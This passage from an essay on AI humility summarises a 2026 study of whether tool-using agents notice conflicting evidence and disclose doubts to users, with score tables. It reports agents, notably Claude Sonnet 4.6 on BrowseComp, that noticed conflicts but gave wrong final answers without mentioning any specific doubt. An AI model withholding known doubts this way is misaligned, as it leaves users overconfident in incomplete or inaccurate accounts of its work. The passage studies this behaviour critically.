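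DeVilling's trivia example is also not a clear case of accurate self-assessment without humility. It is one only if the model's hidden probabilities are its self-estimate. If its self-estimate is instead what it tells users, that estimate is too high. This is easier to settle with people. A doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis and says "You definitely have it" does not believe what she is saying. With a language model, it is much less clear whether the hidden probabilities or the statements to users, if either, count as its beliefs.

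### Agents that notice a conflict without reporting it

*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents notice doubts and tell users about them. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it work in many steps and use tools such as web search. The agents tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5 (GPT-5.2 in one of the paper's lists) in OpenHands, Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B in Nemotron-ToolOrchestra, and Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B in Qwen-Agent.

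The researchers wanted situations in which an agent clearly should have doubts. In some tasks, they gave it two passages with contradictory answers. In others, they used hard questions from GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp, three existing tests that require many steps of searching and reasoning. They first asked each model the questions without tools and selected those it answered wrongly and stood by its answer when asked again. An agent working on one of these questions could find evidence against its own belief. The researchers also ran comparison tasks without these conflicts.

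GPT-5 judged the records of the agents' work, and the researchers calculated three scores:

- *Identify* measures how well an agent recognised specific conflicts or missing facts before its final answer. Agents lose points for missing conflicts and for reporting them in the comparison tasks.
- *Solve* is the share of runs with a recognised conflict in which the agent then used a tool again, never repeated an identical request, and finished the task.
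- *Escalate* covers only the conflict tasks that an agent got wrong. It is the share of those in which the final message told the user about a specific doubt.

These are some of the results on the conflict tasks, in per cent:

| Model | Test | Task accuracy | Identify | Solve | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BrowseComp | 55.2 | 90.0 | 37.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MoNaCo | 8.3 | 33.7 | 37.8 | 13.9 |
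| GPT-5 | GAIA | 51.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | BrowseComp | 8.3 | 32.2 | 59.3 | 41.0 |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | Contradictory passages | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Contradictory passages | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Contradictory passages | 6.5 | Not reported | 0.0 | 49.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp is the clearest example of an agent that noticed conflicts without reporting them. It got about 52 of the 116 conflict questions wrong, and it didn't tell the user about a specific doubt in any of those answers. Its Identify score implies that it had noticed a conflict in at least 31 of those 52 runs. It may have wrongly concluded that it had resolved these conflicts, so it wasn't necessarily hiding them.

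Nemotron did the reverse on the contradictory passages, reporting a doubt in 68% of its wrong answers although it had rarely mentioned one earlier. These tasks required no tools, so an agent could go straight to its final answer and mention the contradiction there.

Across all the agents and tests, higher task accuracy tended to go with lower Escalate scores. This pattern is hard to interpret because it combines different agents, tests and sets of questions. To count as reporting a doubt, an agent had to name a specific conflict or alternative. "I don't know" or "please verify" did not count, so an agent with an Escalate score of zero may still have hedged. On a sample of 50 final answers, GPT-5's judgements matched those of most human annotators 72% of the time.

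In the paper's title, "accurate" means getting the task right. Sun and colleagues did not measure how well the agents' confidence matched their results, and they chose many of the questions because the models had confident false beliefs about them. The study therefore provides no example of accurate self-assessment without humility, though it does show that an agent can notice a doubt without disclosing it.

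The researchers then added a paragraph to the agents' instructions. It asked them to consider whether the evidence supported a different conclusion and to mention any remaining uncertainty in the final answer. On MoNaCo, this made three of the four models below report doubts much more often:

| Model | Escalate before | Escalate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% | 30.1% | 23.2% |
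| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% | 26.9% | 25.9% |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 38.8% | 38.8% | 30.2% | 11.1% |

The effect varied between tests. On BrowseComp, GPT-5's Escalate score rose by 28 points and its accuracy fell by six points. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong answers on that test that included specific doubts rose from zero to only 3.9%, and its accuracy hardly changed.

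Nemotron lost 19 points on MoNaCo without reporting doubts any more often, so disclosure alone does not explain the lower accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the changes were larger than chance would produce. Because Escalate covers only wrong answers, an agent could score 100% by attaching a specific doubt to everything it said. A higher score might therefore reflect better judgement about when to express doubt, or just more hedging.

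Even if the models' judgement did improve, they may have disclosed their doubts only because they were instructed to. Whitcomb and colleagues imagine a greedy manager who learns to own his limitations because his corporation values humility and he wants a promotion. They accept that he has become humble, but deny that his humility is a virtue, because he cares about wealth and rank instead of truth. The manager has at least acquired a lasting disposition, whereas a model that reports its doubts only when instructed to will stop once someone removes the instruction.
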